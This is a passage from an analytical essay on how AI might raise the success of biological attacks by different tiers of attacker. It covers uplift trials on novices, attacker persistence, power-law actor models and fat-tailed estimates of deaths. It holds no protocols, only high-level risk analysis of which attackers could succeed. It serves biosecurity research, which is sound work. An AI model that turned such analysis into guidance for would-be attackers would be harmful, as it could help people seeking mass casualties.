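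It isn't clear how large his adjustment is. He gives 50% in the text, 26% in the table for this parameter, and 33% in one of his summary tables. The summary tables also label these numbers as the share who would be caught or stopped, but he treats them as success rates in his head counts. With 50% instead of 26%, a STEM graduate's overall chance would nearly double, from 0.26% to 0.5%, while the biologists' would stay the same. A change that large in only one tier is enough to matter when the tiers are close.

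In his main AI scenario, laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates and from 20% to 40% for biologists. AI also helps with operations in this scenario, but he leaves the operational success rate unchanged because he thinks AI would let less capable people through the laboratory stage, and their weaker operational skills would roughly cancel the help. He is right to allow for this effect, but nobody has measured either the help or the drop in skill, so his assumption that they roughly cancel is a guess.

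### How long people keep trying

An actor's chance of success also depends on how long they persist. In Righetti's attrition figures, 32% of those who put in a month last three months and 8% last a year. About half of those still working therefore give up with each doubling of the time spent, which implies that 16% last six months and 4% last two years. Righetti drew on case studies of plots, on how much preparation past terrorists did, and on his survey, whose respondents expected slightly faster attrition. He also looked at diets and gym memberships as a sanity check.

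The calculation combines these rates with the survey's median estimates of a STEM graduate's chance of laboratory success after a given amount of work. The table treats anyone who stops before three months as having no chance.

| Time before giving up | Share of those who start | Chance of laboratory success | Contribution to the tier's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 68% | about 0 | 0 |
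| 3 to 6 months | 16% | 0.8% | 0.13 points |
| 6 to 12 months | 8% | 3.5% | 0.28 points |
| 12 months or more | 8% | 7% | 0.56 points |
| Everyone | 100% | | about 1% |

People who last a year make up a twelfth of the starters and well over half of the successes (58% here, 63% in Righetti's own calculation). Righetti concludes that AI would change the tier's success rate much only if it helped people who now quit after three to six months, since most of the serious novices would last no longer than that.

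If AI only made the work faster, its effect would be fairly easy to predict. Under the halving rule, twice as many people last six months as last twelve, so an AI that halved the time required would roughly double the tier's success rate. But speed alone could raise the rate to at most 7%, the rate if every starter made a full year's worth of progress. To reach the 11% in Righetti's scenario, AI would also have to make people better at the work.

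The 10 percentage points he adds to reach 11% also don't account for attackers who quit early. He defines the scenario by an imagined trial in which AI raises the share of STEM graduates who finish a laboratory task within three months by 10 points, and he adds those points to the tier's 1%. But trial participants are supposed to stay for the whole three months, and he estimates that only 32% of attackers would. If those who quit earlier gained nothing and everyone else gained 10 points, the tier would gain about 3 points. A 10-point gain could still be right if AI kept people going who would otherwise have quit, which is plausible, but his calculation doesn't include that.

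He assumes the same perseverance for every tier, but biologists who expect to succeed might well persevere longer. He suggests that later work should test this.

### The trial with 153 novices

When Righetti published his estimate, he knew of no public data on how well non-experts do in a laboratory. There is now one sizeable trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), of which Righetti is a senior author. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet. The other 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory and attempted five tasks without instruction. Three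 of the tasks formed a core sequence that modelled the work of building a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

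Added harm depends on absolute uplift, so the difference in percentage points is more useful here. From these counts, a standard 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 points worse with AI to 7 points better. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have given novices the 10-point gain in Righetti's scenario, even on tasks easier than the ones he had in mind. This is informative because many people expected a big effect. The trial's designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

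But a gain of 2 percentage points is well inside the interval and would triple the 1% success rate that Righetti assigns to STEM graduates. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% with the usual 80% reliability would take more than 750 people in each group, about ten times the size of this trial. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore consistent with both no effect and an effect large enough to change which tier dominates.

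After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the core sequence by coincidence.) An effect of more than about 2.6 times on a single task therefore looks unlikely for those models and users. Cubing 1.4 would not give the effect on three tasks, because the same people tend to succeed at all of them. The model's direct estimate for the core sequence was 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

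People with AI also got further before they failed. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and they finished one of the core tasks about six days sooner. Some of them might have completed the sequence with more time, or they might have got stuck at the same hard step, only a little earlier. We can't tell which from the trial.

### Where the novices failed

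*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), a later reanalysis, gives a real example of a conditional chain. It uses the AI group's notebooks and chat transcripts for one core task, in which participants had to make some planning choices before the hands-on work.

| Stage reached | People | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI group | 77 | |
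| Began the task in earnest | 60 | 78% |
| Made the first planning choice correctly | 33 | 55% |
| Made the second planning choice correctly | 29 | 88% |
| Completed the hands-on work | 12 | 41% |

Among people whose plan could have worked, up to 41% completed the hands-on work. The original trial's data gave a lower rate of 21% (12 of 56), which made a lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle. That rate was based on everyone recorded as getting the first choice right, but the notebooks showed that many of them later used the wrong option.

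This matters for forecasting because the AI was often the source of the bad plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models gave wrong advice on these choices and that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people had planned correctly and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That is close to an upper limit, since the 29 who got the plan right were probably more capable than the 31 who didn't. Doubling the number who finish one of the three tasks would be a real gain, but most novices would still be unable to finish it.

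Tasks done entirely on a computer show much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The study had only 57 participants, 10 of whom did all the written questions, and it measured accuracy on test questions rather than the probability of completing a step in an attack. Still, the AI models working alone often outscored the novices who were using them, so the novices evidently didn't use all the help available.

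Companies' newer trials also mostly test planning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either the new model or a rival model. Because the trial used a rival model for comparison instead of the internet, it measures what releasing the new model would add to what people can already get. Reflection acknowledges that the trial tested neither laboratory skill nor whether the plans would work. It has begun laboratory trials.

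Forecasters were too optimistic about the novices in the 2025 trial, with or without AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%. These errors should lower confidence in the laboratory success rates above, which rest partly on a survey of similar people. After learning the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial with 2026 models. That looks a bit low given the improvement Rodriguez and colleagues found in the models' advice, but no repeat of the trial has settled the question yet.

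Parry and colleagues also asked what a strong result would imply. If a future trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only roughly double the forecast risk. This is partly because the forecast includes laboratory accidents, which better-equipped novices would hardly affect. The rest of the gap presumably reflects the other steps in the chain and the other tiers of attacker.

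### How trial participants differ from attackers

The most obvious difference is that Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory. They also split the work into separate tasks that nobody had to join together. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory and combine the tasks himself. The 6.6% success rate without AI therefore doesn't estimate a novice attacker's chance of success, and it is compatible with Righetti's 1%. The trial also couldn't detect any help that AI might give with the parts it left out.

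Time could bias the result in the other direction. Participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory and were not allowed to study at home. An attacker could work for a year, and the survey's median estimate for STEM graduates rises almost ninefold when the working time increases from three months to twelve.

Motivation is harder to judge. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the protocol, and 84% of them attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Righetti expects about two-thirds of attackers to quit within three months of starting, so the trial's volunteers were probably more persistent than the typical attacker but less driven than the rare attacker who keeps going. Those rare attackers would account for most successes, so it may be wrong to focus on the average participant.

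Supervision also matters. Nobody taught the participants any technique, and the organisers blocked messaging and email so that participants couldn't ask for help. But the participants had safety training, worked in a building that somebody else ran, and had no reason to hide their work. Secrecy would slow an attacker down and limit whom he could consult.

The participants may not be representative of attackers either. Four-fifths were undergraduates and half studied a biological science, so they were better prepared than most of the 200 million people in Righetti's least-trained tier. Attackers select themselves, perhaps because they are unusually confident or reckless. Righetti cites research finding that many lone terrorists are incompetent and prone to operational mistakes.

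Overall, trials probably overstate the success rate, mainly because of the equipment, but it is much less clear whether they overstate uplift. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, Righetti writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real effect. He suggests they may underestimate it because people were still learning to use the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to the AI. However, participants who used AI more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check this.

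### Why one tier's result doesn't carry over to another

The 2025 trial doesn't show how much AI helps a trained biologist. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience changed the effect and found no sign that it did, but everyone in the trial was a novice, so their experience varied very little.

Experts might gain more than novices from the same model because they know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. The planning mistakes that caused many of the novices to fail might have delayed a biologist by only a few minutes. But experts might also gain less, because they have less to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, while experts from neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge.

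A multiplier measured in one tier also cannot always be applied to another, because a success probability cannot exceed 100%. A biologist who starts at 20% can improve at most fivefold, and a state programme that starts at 80% can improve at most 1.25 times, so a tenfold gain measured among novices is impossible in either tier. Carrying over the gain in percentage points is no better, because 10 points would multiply a STEM graduate's chance by 11, from 1% to 11%, but a biologist's by only 1.5, from 20% to 30%.

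Analysts sometimes avoid this problem by multiplying the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which never pushes a probability past 100%. Righetti's scenario takes STEM graduates from 1% to 11%, which multiplies their odds by about 12. The same multiplier would take biologists from 20% to 75%, but he has them reach 40%, which multiplies their odds by 2.7. His assumption that experts gain less is reasonable, but no trial result supports one figure over the other, and the biologists' absolute uplift is 20 percentage points at 40% and 55 at 75%.

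Trials of experts would help, and Righetti, in his post for METR, called for researchers to start piloting them. They are harder to run than trials of novices because teams of specialists are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. Results from more realistic tasks would also be more dangerous to produce or publish. Sample size is less of a problem. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with about 80 experts in each group would probably detect it, whereas a trial of novices would need many hundreds of people to detect a change that could matter just as much.

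## How the number of steps decides which attackers dominate

Each step of an attack stops a larger share of weak attackers than of strong ones, so the number of steps affects which group produces most of the successes. In an invented example, 10,000 weak attackers each have a 0.1 chance of passing a step, and 10 strong attackers each have a 0.9 chance.

| Steps | Successes among 10,000 weak attackers | Successes among 10 strong attackers |
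|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Each extra step eliminates 90% of the weak group's successes but only 10% of the strong group's. With skills unchanged, the weak group leads narrowly at three steps and is well behind at four. A strong attacker is nine times as likely to pass each step, but weak attackers outnumber strong ones 1,000 to 1, so the strong group leads once 9^N exceeds 1,000, where N is the number of steps. This happens when N is just over 3.1.

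### A continuous scale of power

Real attackers don't fall neatly into two groups, and any boundary between tiers is partly arbitrary. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) avoided boundaries by placing every actor on a single scale of "power". The biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments in the paper's full title would sit at different points on that scale.

The model assumes that actors' power follows a power law, so each doubling of power cuts the number of actors by the same factor. Weak actors are therefore extremely common, and a few actors are far stronger than the rest. An actor's chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. The chance is close to zero for very weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle range, and is close to one for very strong actors.

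The model treats the N steps an actor has to pass as independent. That assumption was risky for a whole tier because its members differ in skill, but it is less of a problem here because the model gives actors at each level of power their own chance of success.

*Who Should We Fear More* argues that a successful attack would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps in an attack falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on who succeeds.

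In these findings, an actor dominates if it contributes most of the successful attacks. The findings indicate who would probably be responsible for an attack that had already happened, but not how likely an attack is, how many people it would kill, or how much AI adds to the danger.

### A simplified version of the result

Simple algebra shows why the number of steps decides which attackers dominate. This illustration replaces Sandberg and Nelson's S-shaped curve with a simpler one that rises steadily and then levels off at certainty.

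Let x be an actor's power. Suppose that the density of actors falls as x^(−a), and that the chance of passing a step rises as x^k until it levels off. The number of actors with power between x and 2x is roughly the density multiplied by the width of that band, so it varies as x^(1 − a). The chance of passing all N steps varies as x^(kN). Multiplying the two gives the successes that each doubling of power contributes:

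*successes per doubling of power ∝ x^(kN + 1 − a)*

If the exponent is positive, successes rise with power and strong actors lead. If it is negative, weak actors lead. Strong actors therefore lead when

*kN > a − 1*

If a = 2.5, each doubling of power leaves about 35% as many actors. If k = 0.5, an actor needs four times the power to double the chance of passing a step. With these values, the dominant group shifts from weaker to stronger attackers at N = 3 steps.

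Suppose that power runs from 1 to 1,024 and that only actors at the very top are certain to pass. Only 0.55% of actors have power above 32, which is five doublings from either end of the scale.

| Steps | Effect of doubling power on successes | Share of successes from the strongest 0.55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 0.5 | 3% |
| 2 | × 0.71 | 15% |
| 3 | × 1 | 50% |
| 4 | × 1.41 | 85% |
| 5 | × 2 | 97% |

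Going from two steps to four raises the strong actors' share from 15% to 85%. But if the scale continued past the point where passing is certain, the actors beyond it would contribute less, because they would be rarer and succeed no more often. So when strong actors dominate, the most likely perpetrator is someone just strong enough to pass the steps reliably, who could be much weaker than the most powerful actor in the world.

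An S-shaped curve flattens at the bottom as well as the top, which the illustration leaves out. If the weakest actors have some small chance of succeeding by luck at each step, extra power makes little difference among them, so the most numerous of them contribute the most successes. Successes could then be concentrated at both ends of the power scale, with few in the middle. Extra steps would still favour stronger actors, because a small chance shrinks quickly when multiplied by itself.

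The tipping point of three steps shouldn't be taken as an estimate, because neither a nor k comes from data on attackers. It equals (a − 1) ÷ k, so it is sensitive to both values. With k = 0.25 it would be six steps, and with k = 1 it would be one and a half.

The number of steps, N, also depends on how finely an analyst divides the task. If an analyst splits one step into two, and the chance of passing each half rises as x^0.25, N goes up by one but the attack is the same. The product kN doesn't change, so analysts who disagree about N may still agree about kN. The quantity to estimate is kN, because it measures how steeply the chance of completing the whole attack rises with power.

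A higher intent rate among capable people affects the ranking in much the same way as an additional step. In Righetti's figures, STEM graduates outnumber biology PhDs by about 130 to 1, but his intent rates reduce the ratio among people who make a serious attempt to only about 13 to 1. In the illustration, an intent rate that rises with the square root of power would lower the tipping point from three steps to two.

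### Removing a step or making every step easier

AI could do one step so well that every actor passes it, or it could make every step somewhat easier, so that an actor needs only half as much power as before to have the same chance. These changes can raise the total number of successes by similar amounts but have very different effects on which actors achieve them.

The table starts from four steps in the illustration above and gives expected successes per million serious attempts, rounded to whole numbers.

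| | Weaker 99.45% of actors | Strongest 0.55% | Total | Share from the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13 | 75 | 89 | 85% |
| AI removes one step | 159 | 159 | 317 | 50% |
| AI halves the power needed at every step | 53 | 250 | 303 | 82% |

Removing a step multiplies the weaker group's successes by twelve and the stronger group's by about two. The weakest actors had only a 3% chance of passing that step, while the strongest would have passed it anyway.

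Halving the power needed raises the chance of passing each step by a factor of about 1.4, so the chance of passing four steps rises by a factor of 4. This factor is the same for nearly all attackers, so their ranking hardly changes. The few attackers at the top gain less because they were already almost certain to succeed.

The difference is larger for the successes that AI adds, which matter more for judging AI. The weaker group accounts for 64% of these when AI removes a step, but only 19% when AI makes every step easier. A test that measured only the total increase could not distinguish these cases.

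If AI keeps making every step easier, the weaker actors eventually catch up, because more and more of the strong ones become certain to succeed and stop gaining. In this example, the power needed would have to fall about seventeenfold for the two groups to be level.

AI could also help weak actors more than strong ones at every step, which would lower k. With four steps, lowering k from 0.5 to 0.375 has the same effect as removing one step, since both reduce kN from 2 to 1.5. "Removing a step" therefore includes any help that makes an actor's own ability matter less, not just full automation.

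People who expect weak actors to become the main danger assume changes of this kind. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes most of the risk to bioterrorism. It argues that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available, and that AI could make it much more accessible. This is compatible with the 2020 model, in which weaker actors become the main danger once enough of the steps are no longer needed.

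Recent studies of novices suggest that AI is closer to removing the planning steps than the hands-on ones. If strong actors have their largest advantage in hands-on work, removing the planning steps would change the ranking less than the table suggests.

### One step harder than all the rest

Michael Montague, the biosecurity specialist who counted only 40 to 70 capable Americans, argued in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that the number of weak actors is irrelevant because one step, establishing how an agent spreads outside the laboratory, is so much harder than the others.

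Montague argues that an agent capable of causing a global catastrophe would have to spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it. How it spreads would depend overwhelmingly on the environment it enters, so nobody could predict this from the agent's properties alone. A developer would need evidence from the real world or something very close to it, and more evidence after every change to the design. Montague estimates that this is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps, and concludes that only deliberate, well-resourced developers could succeed.

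He doesn't think this makes states the main threat, because they have easier ways to make war. He thinks the most likely attackers are ideologically motivated organisations big enough to pay for the work and small enough to escape notice. His examples are Aum Shinrikyo and Rajneeshpuram, a religious commune in Oregon.

Montague presents this as a correction to the 2020 model, but he is closer to its stated result than he suggests. He says Sandberg and Nelson argued that individually minor actors, such as biohackers and disgruntled students, together make up "the bulk of the danger". In their abstract, however, they report that the likely perpetrator is highly powered, and that weaker actors overtake only as the number of steps falls. They also report the finding about the hardest step, which his argument relies on.

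Nelson's later work is also closer to the abstract than to his summary. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes an article by Nelson and Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Nelson and Hersman complain that the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglects states and terrorist groups.

### Hard for whom?

An extremely hard step changes which attackers dominate only if strong attackers are much better at passing it. In the example at the start of this section, three steps give 10 successes among the weak attackers and 7.3 among the strong. If a fourth step has a one-in-a-million chance of success for everybody, both totals fall by a factor of a million and the weak attackers still lead.

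Among actors who find every other step easy, only the hard step still affects the chance of success, so strong actors dominate roughly when that step's own k exceeds a − 1. With a = 2.5, doubling an actor's power would have to multiply the chance of passing the step by at least 2.8. A very expensive step could easily meet that condition, because the chance of passing goes from zero to good once an actor can afford it.

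Most of Montague's reasoning treats the step as a cost of this sort, but he also argues that natural systems may be impossible to predict beyond a certain point, however much data anyone collects. Such a limit would stop a well-resourced organisation as surely as a student. To the extent that he is right about this limit, everyone's chance of success falls and the case for worrying mainly about well-resourced actors weakens.

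He also infers his difficulty figures from the complexity of the environment and the need to repeat the work, rather than measuring them. The step is plausibly much harder than the earlier ones, but the argument would support a factor of a hundred about as well as a factor of ten million. If the factor is a hundred, a large enough group of weak actors might still matter.

Montague also claims that AI won't make this step easier, because the obstacle is missing data, not a lack of intelligence. He compares it to solving y = x + 7 without knowing x, which no amount of mathematical skill makes possible. This is a good reason to doubt that a clever model could skip the step, but the cost of collecting and interpreting the data could still fall, which would allow less wealthy groups to attempt it.

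If he is right that AI can't help with this step, an attacker with a one-in-a-million chance of completing it gains almost nothing from AI's help with the earlier steps, however large the relative uplift.

Well-funded groups are also not always competent. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, attributes Aum's difficulties with biological weapons as much to the group's own bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work. Aum is one of Montague's two examples of the organisations that matter most, and it had resources that a lone attacker would lack. Its failure gives some support to his view that the task is hard, but a more competent group might have got further with the same resources.

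The case also fits the 2020 model poorly, because a single scale of power can't describe a group that is rich and inept. If one step requires money, another technical skill and another patience, then strength in one of these helps with only some of the steps. Overall success would rise less steeply with wealth or education than a single-scale model implies, and the number of attackers would matter more.

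### New agents and known ones

Montague's argument depends heavily on its restriction to new agents. A known agent already has a natural way of spreading, so using one removes the step he considers hardest. He accepts this but says that someone who uses a known agent is not a "biotechnological" actor in his sense. His conclusion that poorly resourced actors can't produce a catastrophic biotechnological agent is therefore partly true by definition. He also grants some exceptions, including agriculture.

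Righetti's estimate falls outside the restriction because it concerns individuals trying to make a known virus, so Montague's hard step is no reason to lower its success probabilities. Montague and Righetti could both be right if well-resourced developers dominate the risk from new agents and some tier of individuals dominates the risk from known ones.

Even for new agents, the hard step might not keep weak actors out for good. Montague counts the developer as the actor, whoever eventually uses the agent, and points out that a user is only as capable as the supplier. A weak actor with a strong supplier therefore wouldn't have to pass the hard step. Montague stresses that a solution for one agent doesn't carry over to another, but it would carry over to copies of the same agent. The expected number of such cases depends on how willing or careless the strong developers are, which a scale of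 power doesn't measure.

His remaining argument against worrying about known agents is that they would do less harm, because defenders may already have vaccines, tests and treatments for them. In the early months of COVID-19, by contrast, tests were scarce and nobody was sure whether masks helped. He doesn't claim that known agents are safe, and he treats novelty as a matter of degree. If he is right, the calculation should assign a lower severity to weak actors' successes but still count them.

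## Weighting each tier by the harm it could do

Counting expected successes ranks the tiers correctly only if a success does about the same harm whoever achieves it. That assumption is doubtful, because a state programme or a skilled biologist might kill far more people with one success than a novice would.

Suppose AI adds 20 expected successful attacks a year among a large tier of novices and one among a small tier of experts. If a novice's successful attack kills 1,000 people on average, the novices add 20,000 expected deaths a year. The experts add more only if their successful attacks kill more than 20,000 people on average, 20 times as many as a novice's.

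The historical gap between states and other attackers is much wider than that. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses past cases to estimate how often biological attacks of different sizes occur. The last column of the table multiplies the paper's figures.

| Kind of attack | Attacks per century | Deaths per attack | Deaths per century |
|---|---|---|---|
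| Crime and terrorism | 100 | 1–10 | 100–1,000 |
| Smaller attacks by states | 10 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Larger attacks by states | 1 | 10,000–100,000 | 10,000–100,000 |

Criminals and terrorists carry out about nine times as many attacks as states do, but an average state attack kills about 1,000 times as many people. States therefore account for about 99% of the expected deaths.

These round numbers are based on little data. The rates for states come from 18 actual or possible uses of biological weapons between 1915 and 2000, or about one every five years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie halved that rate because many cases occurred during wars between great powers. The bottom row depends heavily on one Japanese attack in China, which started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. The table also shows total expected harm, but AI might add little to what states can already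 do.

Leaving severity out can produce the opposite ranking. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* (Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues, 2011) describes a threat assessment for the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control. Experts at a workshop gave 20 research activities one score from 1 to 3 for how little expertise they need and another for how little equipment, then multiplied the two. The least demanding activity scored 9, while 13 sophisticated ones scored 1.

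Suk and colleagues concluded that low-tech attacks deserve more attention, because people who discuss biosecurity tend to stress how bad an advanced attack would be and neglect how unlikely it is. That complaint is reasonable, but a ranking by ease alone ignores how much harm each attack would do. Their best-known example of a low-tech attack, by the Rajneeshpuram commune in 1984, made about 751 people ill and put 45 in hospital. Nobody claims that the scores are proportional to the chance of success, but even if they were, an activity that scored 1 would have a higher expected harm than the one that scored 9 if it did more than nine times as much damage.

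### Fat tails and the choice of a cap

The break-even point depends on each tier's average severity, which can be very different from the severity of a typical attack. In a fat-tailed distribution, rare and very large events supply much or all of the average. Earlier researchers had found that casualties from war and terrorism roughly follow a power law. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an exponent of 0.5. If every attack kills at least one person, the chance that an attack kills at least x people is then

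*P(deaths ≥ x) = x^(−0.5)*

Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about 3.2 times rarer. Half of all attacks kill fewer than four people, but one in a thousand kills a million or more.

With no upper limit on deaths, the average of this distribution is infinite. The world's population is finite, so an analyst has to choose a cap, M, and count any larger attack as M deaths. The average then equals the area under the curve of P(deaths ≥ x) between zero and M. The curve stays at 1 up to the first death and falls as x^(−0.5) from there to the cap, which gives

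*average = 1 + ∫₁ᴹ x^(−0.5) dx = 2√M − 1*

| Cap on deaths | Share of attacks that reach the cap | Average deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 62 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,999 |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | 63,245 |
| 8 billion | 0.001% | 178,884 |

Raising the cap from one million to one billion multiplies the average by about 32. With the higher cap, the one in a thousand attacks that kill a million or more people account for 98% of the expected deaths. Leaving out attacks above the cap, instead of counting each as M deaths, changes the average to √M, but raising the cap still multiplies it by about 32.

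The choice of cap can therefore decide which tier ranks first. In the example above, the experts needed more than 20 times the novices' average severity to rank first. Under this power law, average severity grows with the square root of the cap, so the experts' cap would have to be more than 400 times the novices'. An analyst who thought a novice's attack could kill at most 1 million people, and an expert's at most 500 million, would put the experts first. The largest attack in the historical figures killed about 30,000 people, so past data can't support either cap.

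The average also depends on the exponent. With a cap of one billion, an exponent of 0.6 gives an average of about 10,000 deaths, and 0.41, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie use for wars, gives about 346,000. If the exponent were well above 1, the cap would hardly matter. At 1.5, the average is about 3 deaths whether the cap is a million or a billion.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their extrapolation naive and intend it only for order-of-magnitude comparisons. They do have some evidence that extreme events cause most deaths. The September 11 attacks caused the vast majority of American deaths from terrorism, and wars between great powers caused most war deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie conclude that preventing the worst attacks may be the best way to reduce expected deaths.

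But a pattern among attacks that killed up to a few thousand people may not continue up to billions. Most past biological attacks used agents that don't spread from person to person, and an attack that killed a billion people would almost certainly need one that does. Contagion could make very large death tolls more common than the power law implies, but the difficulty of carrying out such an attack could make them much rarer.

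### One death toll for every tier

Righetti estimates severity from natural epidemics instead of past attacks, because there is much more data on epidemics. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He gives a successful attack about a 20% chance of "taking off" into an epidemic (90% interval 10–40%), and expects an epidemic to kill about 2.5 million people (0.1–10 million). Multiplying the two gives 500,000 expected deaths per successful attack. He uses these values for all three of his tiers.

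Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. (He leaves out one study of twentieth-century influenza, which gives about 20 million.) Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million, so well over half of the average in these sources seems to come from epidemics of a size that has hardly ever occurred.

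Righetti's 2.5 million is near the middle of the higher range, but he puts far less weight on the extreme tail. He mostly uses lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. A lognormal distribution with his 90% interval has a median of 1 million deaths and an average of about 2.7 million, and events above 100 million account for only about 3% of that average. This may fit the views of the forecasters he surveyed, who thought human-caused epidemics of that size were far less likely than the natural record implies.

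A cap makes less difference to this distribution than to the power law, but it still matters. In his instructions to reviewers, Righetti calculated that cutting off a similar distribution at 10 million deaths lowers its average from 2.7 million to 1.7 million. His estimate of yearly deaths without AI also depends on how he summarises the tail. His inputs for the three tiers imply about 0.0077 successful attacks a year, and a 20% chance of taking off makes the yearly epidemic risk about 0.15%. Multiplying that by 2.5 million deaths gives about 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. This is apparently because he takes the median of his simulations, and multiplying uncertain factors skews the results so that the median is below the mean.

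Natural epidemics may not be a good guide to deliberate ones. Righetti points out that attackers might choose whatever is easiest to make instead of the deadliest option. But they would be trying to cause harm, so the mildest outcomes should be less common than in nature.

The bigger problem for ranking tiers is that he gives them all the same severity. He suggests that later work should change this. Eleven reviewers (six specialists and five superforecasters) used his model to make their own estimates. In both groups, the median estimates of the chance that an outbreak would take off differed between tiers. One reviewer expected molecular biologists with PhDs to cause 100 to 1,000 times as much harm as STEM graduates. Another thought that the circumstances an outbreak met, not the attacker's technical skill, would determine whether it killed more than 10,000 people.

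Righetti gets his 20% by assuming a 40% chance that any known virus would be suitable, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies a suitable one, and an 80% chance that an outbreak then takes off. (The product is 16%, which he rounds up.) Only the second factor clearly depends on skill, which helps to locate this disagreement. If biologists always chose well and STEM graduates did so a quarter of the time, biologists' attacks would be four times as likely to take off.

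A gap of 100 to 1,000 times would therefore have to come mainly from differences in the death toll. If STEM graduates' epidemics killed 2.5 million people on average, a thousandfold gap would mean that biologists' epidemics killed 2.5 billion, which seems far too high for known viruses. A hundredfold gap is possible if STEM graduates' epidemics kill only tens of thousands of people on average, but nobody has shown that they would.

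A much smaller gap would be enough to change the ranking. Righetti's main AI scenario doubles the STEM graduates' intent rate as well as raising laboratory success in both tiers. On his inputs, the graduates go from 0.6 attempts a year with a 0.26% chance of success to 1.2 attempts with a 2.9% chance, which adds about 0.033 expected successes a year. Biologists still make 0.045 attempts a year, but their chance of success rises from 13% to 26%, which adds about 0.0059. With equal severity, the STEM graduates therefore add about 5.6 times as much harm. But if biologists' attacks were twice as likely to take off and killed three times as many people, the biologists would add slightly more. Differences of that size are quite plausible, and the assumption of equal severity rules them out.

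AI could also make each attack more severe. In a second scenario, Righetti supposes that AI or other technology also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. He raises the chance that the virus takes off to 30% and the average death toll if it does to 10 million. Expected deaths per successful attack rise sixfold to 3 million, although no more people can carry one out. Among the specialists who reviewed his work, the median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose only from 0.6% in the first scenario to 0.8% in the second, but expected deaths rose from 7,000 to 68,000 a year.

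He applies these increases equally to every tier, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In practice, AI might narrow the gap by giving novices a biologist's judgement about what to attempt. It might also widen the gap if only experts could use the more advanced tools or tell whether the results were any good.

### Deaths, disasters or extinction

The comparison so far ranks the tiers by expected deaths. An analyst could instead rank them by the chance that an attack kills more than a fixed number of people, or by the chance that it causes human extinction. All three measures rank the tiers by expected successes if severity has the same distribution in every tier, as in Righetti's model, but they can give different rankings if the distribution varies by tier.

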